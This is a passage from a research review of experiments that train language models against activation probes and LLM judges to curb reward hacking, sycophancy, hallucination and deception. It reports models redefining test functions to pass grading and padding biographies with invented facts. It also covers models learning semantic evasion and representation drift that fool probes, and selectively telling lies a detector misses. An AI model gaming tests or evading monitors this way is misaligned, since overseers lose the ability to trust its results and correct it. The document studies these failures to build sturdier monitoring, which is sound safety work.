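where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards for the same problem. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A small KL penalty keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original.

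The experiments use three tasks in which the model discovers a reward hack by itself, without any prompt or earlier training that encourages cheating. The main one is the coding task in which a program can redefine the function that tests it. It uses medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews. A program gets a reward of 3.0 if it passes all the tests and 0.5 if it compiles. The prompt names the test function but doesn't mention the loophole. An answer counts as a hack if it passes its own version of the tests but fails the real ones.

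In the medical task, the model answers patients' questions. Wong and colleagues added a leading question to each that suggests a diagnosis, and half of these suggestions are wrong. The model earns 1.0 for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, so sycophancy is partly rewarded. In the third task, the model writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person and earns points for detail, factual correctness and quality. The hackable version counts detail twice. Without a monitor, the model learned to pad its biographies with invented facts. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of claims that a checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%.

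Each set-up ran ten times with different seeds, which fix a run's random choices and the order of its training data. A coding run counted as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, as they did in all ten unmonitored runs.

Their standard probe used the attention design from the Gemini work and read layer 22 of the model's 36. They trained it on examples of deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance unrelated to the coding task. This limitation is realistic because developers often have no examples of a hack before a model discovers it in training. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) gives some support for the attention design. It found that monitors that average per-token scores were more fragile under training pressure than monitors that use attention or take the maximum score.

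For comparison, a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, served as a judge. Its prompt described the task and reward hacking in general but didn't mention the loophole. In the basic set-up, an answer that the probe or the judge flagged had 3.0 subtracted from its reward, as much as a correct solution earned.

### Semantic evasion comes first

The model still hacked in most runs. With the probe, it ended up slightly worse at programming than before training. Training with the judge made it slightly better, but still far behind a model trained without the loophole.

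Wong and colleagues tracked both kinds of evasion by comparing the probe's scores on the original model's activations with its scores on the trained model's. In every run with the probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and the drift appeared only after hacking had become a dominant behaviour. Examining only the final model would have revealed both but not their order.

The probe's existing errors were enough for the model to start hacking without changing its activations. A method that only keeps the activations stable would therefore not have stopped these runs from hacking, though it could have kept the probe useful afterwards.

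The drift averaged −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12) and was strongest around the monitored layer. To see how far it had spread, Wong and colleagues checked four other layers with probes that had not been used in training. Scores also fell at layer 18, did not change at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. In this experiment, a second probe far from the monitored layer would probably have kept working.

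Wong and colleagues point out that earlier work had not found representation evasion with an ordinary reward penalty. The drift they measured may occur because the model's activations and outputs depend on the same weights. Suppose the model writes two nearly identical hacks for the same problem. The probe scores one 0.4 and the other 0.6, and the alarm threshold is 0.48. The first keeps its reward of 3.5, and the second's reward drops to 0.5. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the first and weakens whatever led to the second. Those computations also run when the model processes other hacks, including ones it wrote earlier in training, so the scores of those texts can fall too. This account is a conjecture, because Wong and colleagues did not trace the cause of the drift.

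### Why random errors do less harm

Wong and colleagues used simulated monitors to test how much of the failure was due to inaccurate monitors. They randomly flipped some of the true labels to create monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy, whose mistakes followed no pattern. The monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacks and at preserving the model's programming skill.

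Some arithmetic shows what a monitor has to achieve. Let $R$ be the share of hacks it flags, $F$ the share of honest answers it flags, $c$ the penalty, and $p$ the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem. If every hack fools the tests, the expected rewards are

$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - cR \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3p - cF$$

and honesty pays better when

$$c\,(R - F) > 3\,(1 - p)$$

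By the time hacking broke out, the model was solving about 35% of the problems. With the 90% monitor and a penalty of 3.0, a hack was then worth 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The table applies the same formula to the other monitors, using the rates that Wong and colleagues measured on coding answers before training. These rates were quite different from the false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the probe's own validation data, which they used to set its thresholds.

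| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Solve rate above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 36% |
| Probe, low threshold | 88% | 40% | 52% |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 59% |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Probe, high threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 88% |

At a solve rate of 35%, hacking had a higher expected reward under the standard probe even if the model never learned to evade it. This explains part of the failure, but not why the judge didn't clearly outperform the 70% simulated monitor, as it should have.

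The judge's errors had a pattern that a model can learn to exploit. Under the 90% simulated monitor, every kind of hack is worth 0.8 on average, because nothing in the text predicts which ones will get through. Under a real monitor, any kind of hack that is always missed is worth the full 3.5, so semantic evasion can push $R$ towards zero. The table's rates for real monitors are therefore only starting values, while those for simulated monitors stay fixed throughout the run. Wong and colleagues recommend testing monitors for robustness and uncorrelated errors instead of relying on accuracy alone.

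Adding more judges may not solve this problem. In three runs that used Qwen3 235B to penalise the model, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might not share these weaknesses. More capable judges did lose less accuracy during training, although all the judges had performed similarly beforehand. Letting the judges reason before answering helped one and hurt another.

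### Fitting the probe to the hack itself

A probe trained on examples of the hack should make fewer errors for the model to exploit. Wong and colleagues fitted one on answers from the first three unmonitored coding runs, after the model had learned to hack. Its AUROC on held-out answers was 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the out-of-domain probe.

This probe prevented hacking, with a drift of 0.0, when Wong and colleagues repeated the same three runs. On seven new seeds it still suppressed hacking, but drift averaged −0.32 (95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.27), at least as much as with the out-of-domain probe. The seeds shared a task and starting model and differed mainly in the order of the problems, but that was enough to remove the protection against drift. To restore it, a developer would have to let each run go wrong, fit a probe on the result, and repeat the run with that probe, which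 Wong and colleagues judge too expensive for most production training.

In the new seeds, the activations drift even though the model rarely hacks. One run with the low-threshold, out-of-domain probe suggests that the drift can remove false alarms. No hacks appeared in this run, but the probe initially flagged about 60% of the answers, all of them incorrectly. Over 400 steps, the activations drifted by about −0.2 and the flags almost disappeared, which made the probe more accurate on the training answers.

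Penalising false alarms in that run made the probe worse at detecting real hacks. When Wong and colleagues tested it on a separate set of known hacks, it caught 89% of them before the run and 48% afterwards. Anyone watching the run would have thought it was succeeding, because they would have seen no hacks and fewer and fewer alarms. But if a hack had appeared later in training, the probe would have had about an even chance of missing it.

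### How strong should the penalty be?

Wong and colleagues measure the pressure from a monitor with what they call monitor reward dominance:

$$D = \text{average over the first 20 steps of } \frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}$$

Dominance is the monitor's penalty divided by the rest of the reward, which is given for compiling and for passing the tests. If the penalty averages 0.3 per answer and the rest of the reward averages 1.2, dominance is 0.25. It is measured early, before any hacking emerges, so it describes the set-up and is not a result of the hacking.

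They varied dominance by setting the penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the value of a correct answer, by moving the probe's threshold, and by comparing a fixed penalty for flagged answers with a progressive one that grows with the probe's score. The progressive penalty carries more information about the probe, because lowering an answer's score raises the reward slightly even when the score is already well below the threshold.

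More dominance was correlated with less hacking (−0.65) and, more weakly, with more negative drift (−0.24). Squaring these correlations suggests that dominance accounts for roughly 42% of the variation in hacking and 6% of the variation in drift. There is a trade-off, but the evidence for increased drift is much weaker than the evidence for reduced hacking.

Weak penalties failed because the model learned to hack despite them, without needing to evade the probe. This matches the formula above. At a solve rate of 35%, the standard probe would need a penalty of about 4.7 before honesty earned more reward than hacking, and the usual penalty was 3.0.

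Doubling the penalty to 6.0 passes that threshold, but 40% of the runs with a progressive penalty of that size degenerated. The model stopped solving problems but did not take up the hack either. The penalty was now almost as large as the reward for a correct answer, and in many groups most answers lost reward, including honest ones that the probe had wrongly scored as suspicious. A few worthless answers, such as a program that just returned its input, happened to get low probe scores. They earned more reward than other wrong answers, so training reinforced them until they became dominant. Drift in the runs that collapsed under probes averaged −0.62, by far the largest in the study. Overall, only 12 of 670 training runs collapsed this way, and a couple of those had other causes.

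In the most extreme case, the probe supplies the whole reward. In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles, using the score from a probe for correct answers as the only reward. The score rose to about 0.99 while the model's accuracy fell by 22 to 25 percentage points, because the model had adopted the style of correct solutions but not their arithmetic.

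### Dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them

In screening, the developer leaves a flagged answer out when computing the advantages, and the answer affects the update only through the KL penalty. Screening therefore neither reinforces the hack nor discourages it.

Screening with probes eliminated representation drift in Wong and colleagues' coding runs. This fits the conjecture about two nearly identical hacks, one flagged and one unflagged. With a penalty, training compares the two and moves the weights towards whatever distinguishes the unflagged one. Screening removes the flagged hack from the comparison. But the unflagged hack still earns its full reward, so semantic evasion remained, and in some runs the model learned to hack that way. Screening with judges brought no improvement.

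Screening can fail even when it catches every hack. Wong and colleagues screened with the true labels, so no hacks contributed to training, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. They counted an answer as a hack only if it successfully replaced the test function and failed the real tests. Failed attempts to replace the function therefore stayed in the data, as did correct solutions that also replaced it. Those correct solutions earned full reward, so replacing the function became more common, and hacks followed. A penalty avoids this because it makes the hack itself worse than the alternatives. Screening was also unreliable for Fel and colleagues, who trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reach a target number by arithmetic. The prompt gave only a range for the target, but a forbidden file held the exact number. When they removed every answer that opened the file, the behaviour still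 appeared in two of three runs.

Wong and colleagues respond by pairing screening with a low threshold. The probe then removes many of the attempted hacks along with the successful ones, but it also discards more honest answers. This can hinder training considerably, because having fewer answers per problem shrinks the effective batch, and the model learns nothing from groups in which all the remaining answers have the same reward.

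### Easier problems

The inequality above also depends on the solve rate $p$. On a problem that the model can never solve, an honest attempt earns at most 0.5, and only a hack that the monitor misses can earn more. Wong and colleagues tested the effect of the solve rate by changing the mix of coding problems while keeping their number fixed. The model initially solved 20% of the standard set, 38% of a medium set and 49% of an easy one.

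The model hacked in 60% of unmonitored runs on the easy set and in all of them on the standard set. On the easy set, hacking also started about 70 steps later on average. Probes and judges did better on easier problems too. Extending the easy-set runs from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the hacking rates, which suggests that the easy set does more than postpone hacking. Using easier problems may be the most attractive of the measures tested because it puts no optimization pressure on the monitor, but a developer who trains a model to solve hard problems can't leave them out.

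### Do the lessons carry over?

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the medical and biography tasks. For both kinds of monitor, they lowered the threshold and switched to easier problems. They also replaced the probe's penalties with screening and used a more capable model as the judge.

| Task | Monitor | Change in hacking after the redesign, compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|
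| Medical chat | Probe | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | −23.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | −9 points |
| Biography | Judge | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, both monitors reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with almost no loss of accuracy. The basic probe penalty had not reduced it. In the biography task, the redesigned judge suppressed the invented facts, but the probe mostly failed to. Easier problems and screening made the probe slightly worse.

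The medical probe did no better than the biography probe in tests before training, so those tests don't explain why their results differed during training. The medical probe had an AUROC of 0.65, and at the threshold that worked it flagged 75% of sycophantic answers and 48% of the others. The biography probe had an AUROC of 0.68 and flagged 68% of hallucinated biographies and 32% of the rest, but during training it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged. A developer could not have used the advance tests to determine which probe to trust.

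These gains also depended on labelled examples from the tasks, which Wong and colleagues used to choose the final thresholds for both probes. A developer facing an unknown hack wouldn't have such examples. They suggest that the developer could instead set the thresholds using the share of false alarms in the first 15 to 20 steps. They also stress that no intervention removed hacking completely without some loss of performance.

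### How the results changed, and what larger models add

The project's first results were more encouraging. In December 2025, a probe penalty had stopped the coding hack in all three runs, and penalties had worked better than screening. That probe was trained on examples of the hack, and the runs lasted 200 steps. The later experiments ran for 400 steps, used ten seeds, and made a probe trained without such examples the standard case. They revealed the drift and the failures. The claims for the redesigned monitors also became more modest. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wong and colleagues reported cutting hacking from 70–100% to 0%. According to the November 2026 text, some interventions brought it back to the level before training.

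All of this evidence comes from one small model, and from loopholes that researchers can check for with a program or a reference answer. Hacks in real training are likely to be more varied and harder to define. Larger models might find subtler ways around a monitor, and it might be harder to fit a good probe to them.

So far, though, the results from larger models look better. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems with three known ways to fool the grader. Before training, they had another model write examples of these exploits, ran the text through GPT-OSS-20B, and fitted two monitors on its activations: a linear probe, and a small network that follows how the activations develop over a whole answer. During training, both monitors affected only the reward.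 Flagged tokens lost some reward, and heavily flagged answers lost their reward for passing the tests. Both monitors kept hacking low in all three seeds for 720 steps, and the model solved more problems honestly than one trained without a monitor. After training, the network still caught nearly all of a set of known hacks. With a simpler detector, based on the difference of means, the reward collapsed and the run stopped early.

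Within about ten updates, Fel and colleagues' detached penalties likewise stopped their model from opening the forbidden file. The original probe remained usable, although its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90.

These experiments differ from Wong and colleagues' failures in more than size. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fitted their monitors on examples of the exploits they wanted to prevent, and Fel and colleagues fitted their probe on the model's own permitted and forbidden actions. In both cases the penalty worked before hacking could take over, whereas in Wong and colleagues' standard runs the activations began to drift only after hacking had taken over. A specific probe applied early may therefore avoid much of the drift. But specificity and early timing can't be the whole explanation, because Wong and colleagues' in-domain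 probe was just as specific and stopped the hacking on new seeds, yet the activations still drifted.

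## Does it matter which copy of the model the probe reads, and whether gradients pass through it?

Wong and colleagues detached the probe's score, so no gradient passed through it, but they computed the score from the activations of the model they were training, and those activations drifted. A developer could change either choice. Attaching the score lets the gradient flow through the probe into the activations. Alternatively, the probe can read the activations of a frozen copy of the model as it processes the trained model's output, and training doesn't change that copy's weights.

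### Three arrangements

As before, let $c_\theta(y)$ be the penalty that a probe gives text $y$ when it reads the live model, and $c_0(y)$ the penalty when it reads a frozen reader. The gradient has an activation term, which changes how a given text scores, and a sampling term, which changes what the model writes. Detaching the score removes only the activation term.

| Arrangement | Penalty | What the gradient changes | Can an unchanged text's score fall? |
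|---|---|---|---|
| Attached, live model | $c_\theta(y)$ | The text's score, and usually the choice of text | Yes, training pushes it down |
| Detached, live model | $c_\theta(y)$ | The choice of text | Yes, as a side effect |
| Detached, frozen reader | $c_0(y)$ | The choice of text | No |

Suppose a hack scores 0.9 at the start. With an attached score, every update pushes down the score of that exact text, which may reach 0.2 without any change in wording. With a detached score on the live model, no gradient directly lowers the score. But if the weights change for another reason and the hack's score happens to fall to 0.5, the hack loses less reward at the next step, so training favours it more than before. With a frozen reader, the hack scores 0.9 however the live model's activations change, so changing them doesn't reduce the penalty.

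Semantic evasion is still possible, because the frozen reader's probe may give some other version of the hack a low score. Any grader that scores finished text has the same weakness. In *hacktrace* (2026), a study of reward hacking in code, the model evaded a penalty based only on word frequencies by changing its wording.

A frozen reader also loses some of the advantages of probes. Its activations show how the original model processes the text, not what the trained model was computing when it wrote the text. If the trained model has since learned that a claim is false but states it anyway, the frozen reader may still represent the claim as true, and a deception probe would miss the lie. The developer must also run a second model during training.

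### The forbidden file

Fel and colleagues compared all three arrangements on their arithmetic task with the forbidden file, using Qwen3.5-9B. The model received a higher reward if it needed fewer attempts. The target was always the lowest number in the range given in the prompt, so the model could get the full reward either by opening the file or by noticing this pattern, which Fel and colleagues counted as honest.

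They took the highest probe score on any token of an answer, measured how far it was above or below the average for the 32 answers to the same problem, and subtracted a multiple of the result from the reward. Without a penalty, the share of answers in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. With the penalty, all three arrangements nearly eliminated opening the file, and honest solving reached 96% to 98% by the end of training. Behaviour on this task therefore gave no reason to prefer one arrangement to another.

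Fel and colleagues ran answers written by the original model through each trained model and applied the original probe. After 150 updates, the probe's balanced accuracy had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57 (0.5 is guessing) when gradients passed through the score. It was between 0.87 and 0.90 in the other arrangements, including the one where the probe read a frozen copy of the model. Shifting activations earns no reward when the probe reads a frozen copy, so some of this smaller loss is probably an ordinary side effect of training. Refitted probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every arrangement.

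Fel and colleagues then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, with the best move in another forbidden file. None of the models had trained on chess. The original model opened the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. The model trained on arithmetic without a penalty opened it in 99% and solved 1% honestly. Every model trained with a probe penalty opened it in at most 0.4%. These models solved 48% to 60% honestly when the penalty had used their own activations, attached or detached, and 71% when it had used a frozen reader.

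Freezing may not explain the better chess result. Fel and colleagues name a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the frozen reader when they describe the experiment, but they refer to a "frozen base" model in their results. If the reader was the larger model, its size may have helped.

### Rewards from a frozen reader

Probes that read a frozen copy of the model can also supply a reward for good behaviour. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this approach to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is invented. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must decide, in a separate context, whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes read the original model's activations to score the retractions and corrections. The reward is this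 score multiplied by the original model's written ratings of whether the reply is legible and on topic.

Prasad and colleagues trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. They estimate that using Gemini as the grader for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, whereas computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but the trained model on its own accounted for only 10 of those percentage points. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The corrections themselves accounted for the other 13 points, with the probes choosing the best of 32 attempts at each. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training,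 so it did not reduce hallucinations by saying less.

The reward probes also seemed to keep working after training, choosing corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's, so a developer could then use the trained model alone. But this was a single run, and the test depended only on how the probes ranked the 32 attempts. If all the scores had fallen equally, the ranking would have stayed the same even though an alarm with a fixed threshold might have stopped working. Prasad and colleagues also used much the same Gemini-based process to train the probes and evaluate the results, so if Gemini consistently misjudged certain claims, the evaluation could have repeated the mistake. They checked labels by hand to reduce this risk, and they acknowledge that further optimization might still defeat the frozen reader.

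Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, chose a frozen reader so that the model in training could not raise its reward by shifting its activations. They trained a model to write practice problems for other models, called solvers. A problem is useful if the solver gets it right only some of the time, and a probe predicted this from the frozen reader's activations. For one solver, the share of coding problems that were useful rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. They measured this by running the solver, so the gain was not just a higher probe score. But optimizing against a single fixed probe also made the problems collapse onto one topic. Training several probes and using their lowest score reduced the collapse.

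### Training through a probe that keeps up with the model

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, took the opposite approach. They attached the score to the live model and refitted the probe after every update. They worked with two models that readily answer harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour. At each step the model wrote answers, the probe scored every token, and training minimised the average of

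$$\max(0,\; 1 + s)$$

where $s$ is the token's score and positive scores indicate harm. The loss is zero once every score is −1 or lower. A KL penalty preserved the model's behaviour on ordinary requests. After each update, Libon and colleagues continued fitting the probe on the same 1,500 labelled answers, using the updated model's activations.

For comparison, they also ran the method with a probe that never changed, which they call "frozen" even though it still read the live model. The loss went to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved together in the direction that lowered the probe's score. Suppose harmful tokens score +2 and harmless ones −2. If every activation moves so that its score falls by 3, the scores become −1 and −5. The loss is then zero and the probe flags nothing, but the two kinds of token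 are as far apart as before.

Refitting the probe removes the benefit of this shift because the new probe's threshold falls between the two groups again, so harmful tokens score above zero. During training, the refitted probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, and harmfulness fell substantially. Libon and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes and tested it on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with several linear probes per layer.

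The harmless answers were often strange. When asked how to make a bomb, the retrained Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". At most 1% of answers were explicit refusals, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. This is plausibly because the loss acts only through the activations. It moves them towards the region that the probe classifies as harmless, but includes no examples of good replies. Answers stayed coherent after the honesty training.

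Libon and colleagues then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. They conclude that training against probes need not make a model harder to monitor. But new probes did just as well in the runs where the models had evaded a fixed linear probe, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90. A successful refit therefore shows that a developer with trusted labels could build another monitor, but not that the behaviour improved or that the existing monitor still works.

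### The same task with detached scores

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment and tested the original probe. In their detached runs, the reward consisted only of the score and the KL penalty, and the score came from a difference of means instead of a fitted probe. From each run, they chose the least harmful version of the model that kept 95% of its performance on standard benchmarks and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts. These are the results for Mistral.

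| Arrangement | Harmfulness | Original probe's AUROC | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% |
| Attached, live model, refitted probe | 0.16 | 0.64 | 98% |
| Detached, live model, refitted direction | 0.01 | 0.84 | 80% |
| Detached, frozen reader | 0.01 | 0.84 | 80% |

On Llama, the original probe's AUROC was 0.52 after attached training and 0.85 after either kind of detached training.

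These comparisons change several things at once, so Fel and colleagues ran two controls. The first compared the same kind of fitted probe used as an attached loss and as a detached reward. After 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC was 0.58 to 0.64 with the attached loss, whether or not they refitted the training probe, and 0.84 to 0.86 with the reward. The second added an attached score on the live model to a loss that used a frozen reader. This lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each setting had only one seed, but the controls are good evidence that the attached gradient causes most of the damage to the original probe's performance.

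In a longer attached run on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30 after 400 updates, meaning that it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. The activations therefore did not all shift by the same amount, since that would have left the AUROC unchanged. Probes fitted to the original model's other layers also lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, although the training probe read layer 19. Keeping a spare probe a few layers away would not have solved the problem.

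The detached runs reduced harmfulness further, but detaching may not be the reason, because the choice of direction made a large difference on its own. When Fel and colleagues forced each answer to begin as though the model were complying, the frozen reader's difference-of-means direction brought harmfulness down to 0.02 to 0.04, while fitted probes on the same reader left it at 0.31 to 0.44.

In Fel and colleagues' two tasks, detaching the score protected the original probe, while freezing the reader added little measurable protection. Freezing ensures that a given text's score stays the same throughout training, but the model can still change the text it writes. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama with a frozen reader, harmfulness was 0.01 and the original probe's AUROC was still 0.85 to 0.86. But the answers to harmful requests had become long moralising passages or strings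 of refusals, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts. A model can therefore keep lowering its score by changing its wording after the intended change is complete, though this isn't semantic evasion, because the harmful content was gone.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that developers can safely train with probes. Its staff wrote both this study and *Features as Rewards*, and one of them, Connor Watts, also co-wrote *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*. Work at Carnegie Mellon supports the main finding about gradients. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried using their monitors as direct loss penalties, and by step 720 every monitor had stopped flagging hacks at its original threshold. Using the score as a reward instead suppressed hacking more consistently.

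### A penalty on what the model uses

Fel and colleagues' sycophancy experiment doesn't fit any of the three arrangements. The researchers trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which normally makes the model more likely to abandon its answer when a user objects. But a language model judged fewer than 1% of the training examples sycophantic, so a probe had little visible sycophancy to penalise. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward barely reduced this effect.

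One method penalised how much the model's preference between two answers depended on its sycophancy direction. The gradient passed through the activations, but the penalty did not simply reward a low probe score. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level while the model kept the benchmark gains from the training. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, a much smaller drop than in the attached harmfulness runs. A refitted linear probe separated the test examples perfectly throughout, but the test was easy because all the examples came from five pairs of stock replies, such as an apology for a mistake or a statement that the model stood by its answer.

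### Why the studies disagree

Libon and colleagues say that their method preserves monitorability, while Fel and colleagues find that it badly damages the monitor. Both can be right, because Libon and colleagues tested refitted probes and Fel and colleagues tested the original one. In Fel and colleagues' attached runs, refitted probes recovered an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. In practice, the outcome depends on whether the developer knows that a refit is needed and has trustworthy labels for it.

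Detached scores on a live model led to clear drift in Wong and colleagues' experiments but left the original probe usable in others, and this difference is harder to explain. *hacktrace* also reports a good result from subtracting a probe score from the reward. Qwen3-14B cheated in 4.0% of its passing answers, compared with 95.9% without the penalty, and the probe's AUROC on the model's own output was 0.993.

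Part of the disagreement may come from what the studies measure. Wong and colleagues report drift, the average change in a probe's score, while the other studies mostly report how well the probe separates good cases from bad. If every score falls by 0.24, drift is −0.24, but AUROC, which measures separation, doesn't change. The studies also test probes on different texts. Fel and colleagues used answers written before training or taken from a dataset, and activations may shift more on the kinds of text that the trained model has learned to write.

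The form of the penalty could also matter. Wong and colleagues' standard penalty applied only to answers that scored above a threshold, so it disappeared if drift lowered every hack's score below that threshold. In the forbidden-file task, Fel and colleagues compared each answer's score with the others in its group. Lowering all the scores equally would leave every reward unchanged, and an answer that opened the file would still lose reward relative to one that did not.

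Repeating Wong and colleagues' coding runs with the probe reading a frozen copy of the model would help separate these explanations. If the live model's activations drifted just as far, the drift could not be a response to any reward for lowering the probe's score. If the drift disappeared, the choice of copy would matter more than Fel and colleagues' results suggest.

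## Is it safer to use a probe only when labelling training data?

Even with a frozen reader, the probe's score affects the model's reward at every step, so training can keep finding new wording that the probe misjudges. A developer can go further and use the probe only before training begins, to score a fixed set of answers. The scores then affect only how people label those answers. Cundy and Gleave (2025), at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested this method in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* and called it Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD).

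### How SOLiD works

In preference learning, labellers compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. A labeller who doesn't notice a plausible lie may prefer it to an honest answer, and the model then learns to tell plausible lies. Careful labellers could prevent this by checking every answer, but they cost too much to use on a whole dataset. SOLiD uses a probe to decide which answers they should check:

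1. Careful labellers mark a small number of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the developer fits a probe to the original model's activations on those answers.
2. The probe scores every answer in a much larger set of pairs. Answers that score above a threshold go to a careful labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one.
3. The labellers' judgements determine which answer in each pair counts as preferred and which as rejected.
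4. The developer trains the model on these preferences without using the probe again.

Cundy and Gleave tested the method on DolusChat, a dataset they built with about 65,000 examples. Each example contains background facts, a question about one of them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to fit the probe, a logistic regression on the model's middle layer, another 5% for testing, and the remaining 90% for preference learning, mostly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

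They simulated the labellers with a simple rule. A lie that the probe misses is worth +2, because the cheap labeller likes it, a truthful answer is worth +1, and a lie that the probe flags is worth −1. The chance that a labeller prefers the lie to the truth is

$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

For an undetected lie this is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or about 73%. For a detected lie it is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1} + e^1)$, or about 12%. (Cundy and Gleave's text gives 5%, but their reward values imply 12%.)

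### When lying should pay

Suppose a model always lies, and its lies resemble those in the dataset. If the probe detects a share $p$ of them, the average reward is

$$2(1 - p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

Honesty earns 1, so indiscriminate lying pays better only if $p$ is below one third. At a TPR of 70%, it would earn −0.1.

In practice the model is trained on preferences, not on these rewards, but the threshold is similar. On average, labellers prefer the lie in a fraction $0.73 - 0.61p$ of pairs, which falls below half when $p$ exceeds about 0.38.

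The same formula shows why SOLiD might appeal to a developer. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. Finding 300 lies to fit a probe takes about 3,000 careful labels. A probe with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% then flags another 15,000 answers, for a total of 18,000 labels. Lying earns 2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.4. The same number of random checks would cover only 15% of the lies, and lying would earn 1.55, more than honesty. This advantage disappears when lies are common. In DolusChat, where half the answers are lies, using as many random checks as SOLiD needs labels would also make lying earn less than honesty.

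### What the models learned

Cundy and Gleave first trained models with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Wong and colleagues also used. GRPO needs a reward for every new answer, so they trained a reward model to predict the labellers' preferences. The reward model was a copy of the language model that outputs a single score. When the probe's TPR was above 90%, the trained models were mostly honest. When it was below about 70% to 75%, more than 85% of their answers were deceptive, although according to the formula, indiscriminate lying shouldn't be worthwhile until the TPR falls below 33%.

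This is because the models lied selectively. The TPR describes the lies in the dataset, and a trained model can tell different ones. At a TPR of 70%, 30% of the dataset's lies still receive the highest reward. If the reward model learns to recognise them from their text, GRPO makes similar lies more common, and the probe catches a smaller share of the model's lies. Once that share is below a third, lying gets a higher average reward than honesty, and that reward approaches 2 as the model specialises. This is semantic evasion, which also occurs in experiments that apply the penalty directly during reinforcement learning. Here, though, the model learns about the probe's errors indirectly, through the reward model.

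Lowering the TPR also gives the reward model more of these errors to learn from. At a TPR of 95%, the 58,500 training pairs contain about 2,900 undetected lies, and at 70% they contain about 17,500. Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the numerical rewards instead of the preferences, to stand in for a more capable one. It recognised about 70% of undetected lies when the TPR was around 60%, but only about 35% when the TPR was 88%. At the same TPR, GRPO generally produced more deception with this reward model than with the first. This suggests the problem could be worse in more capable systems, whose reward models should need fewer examples to learn which lies a probe misses.

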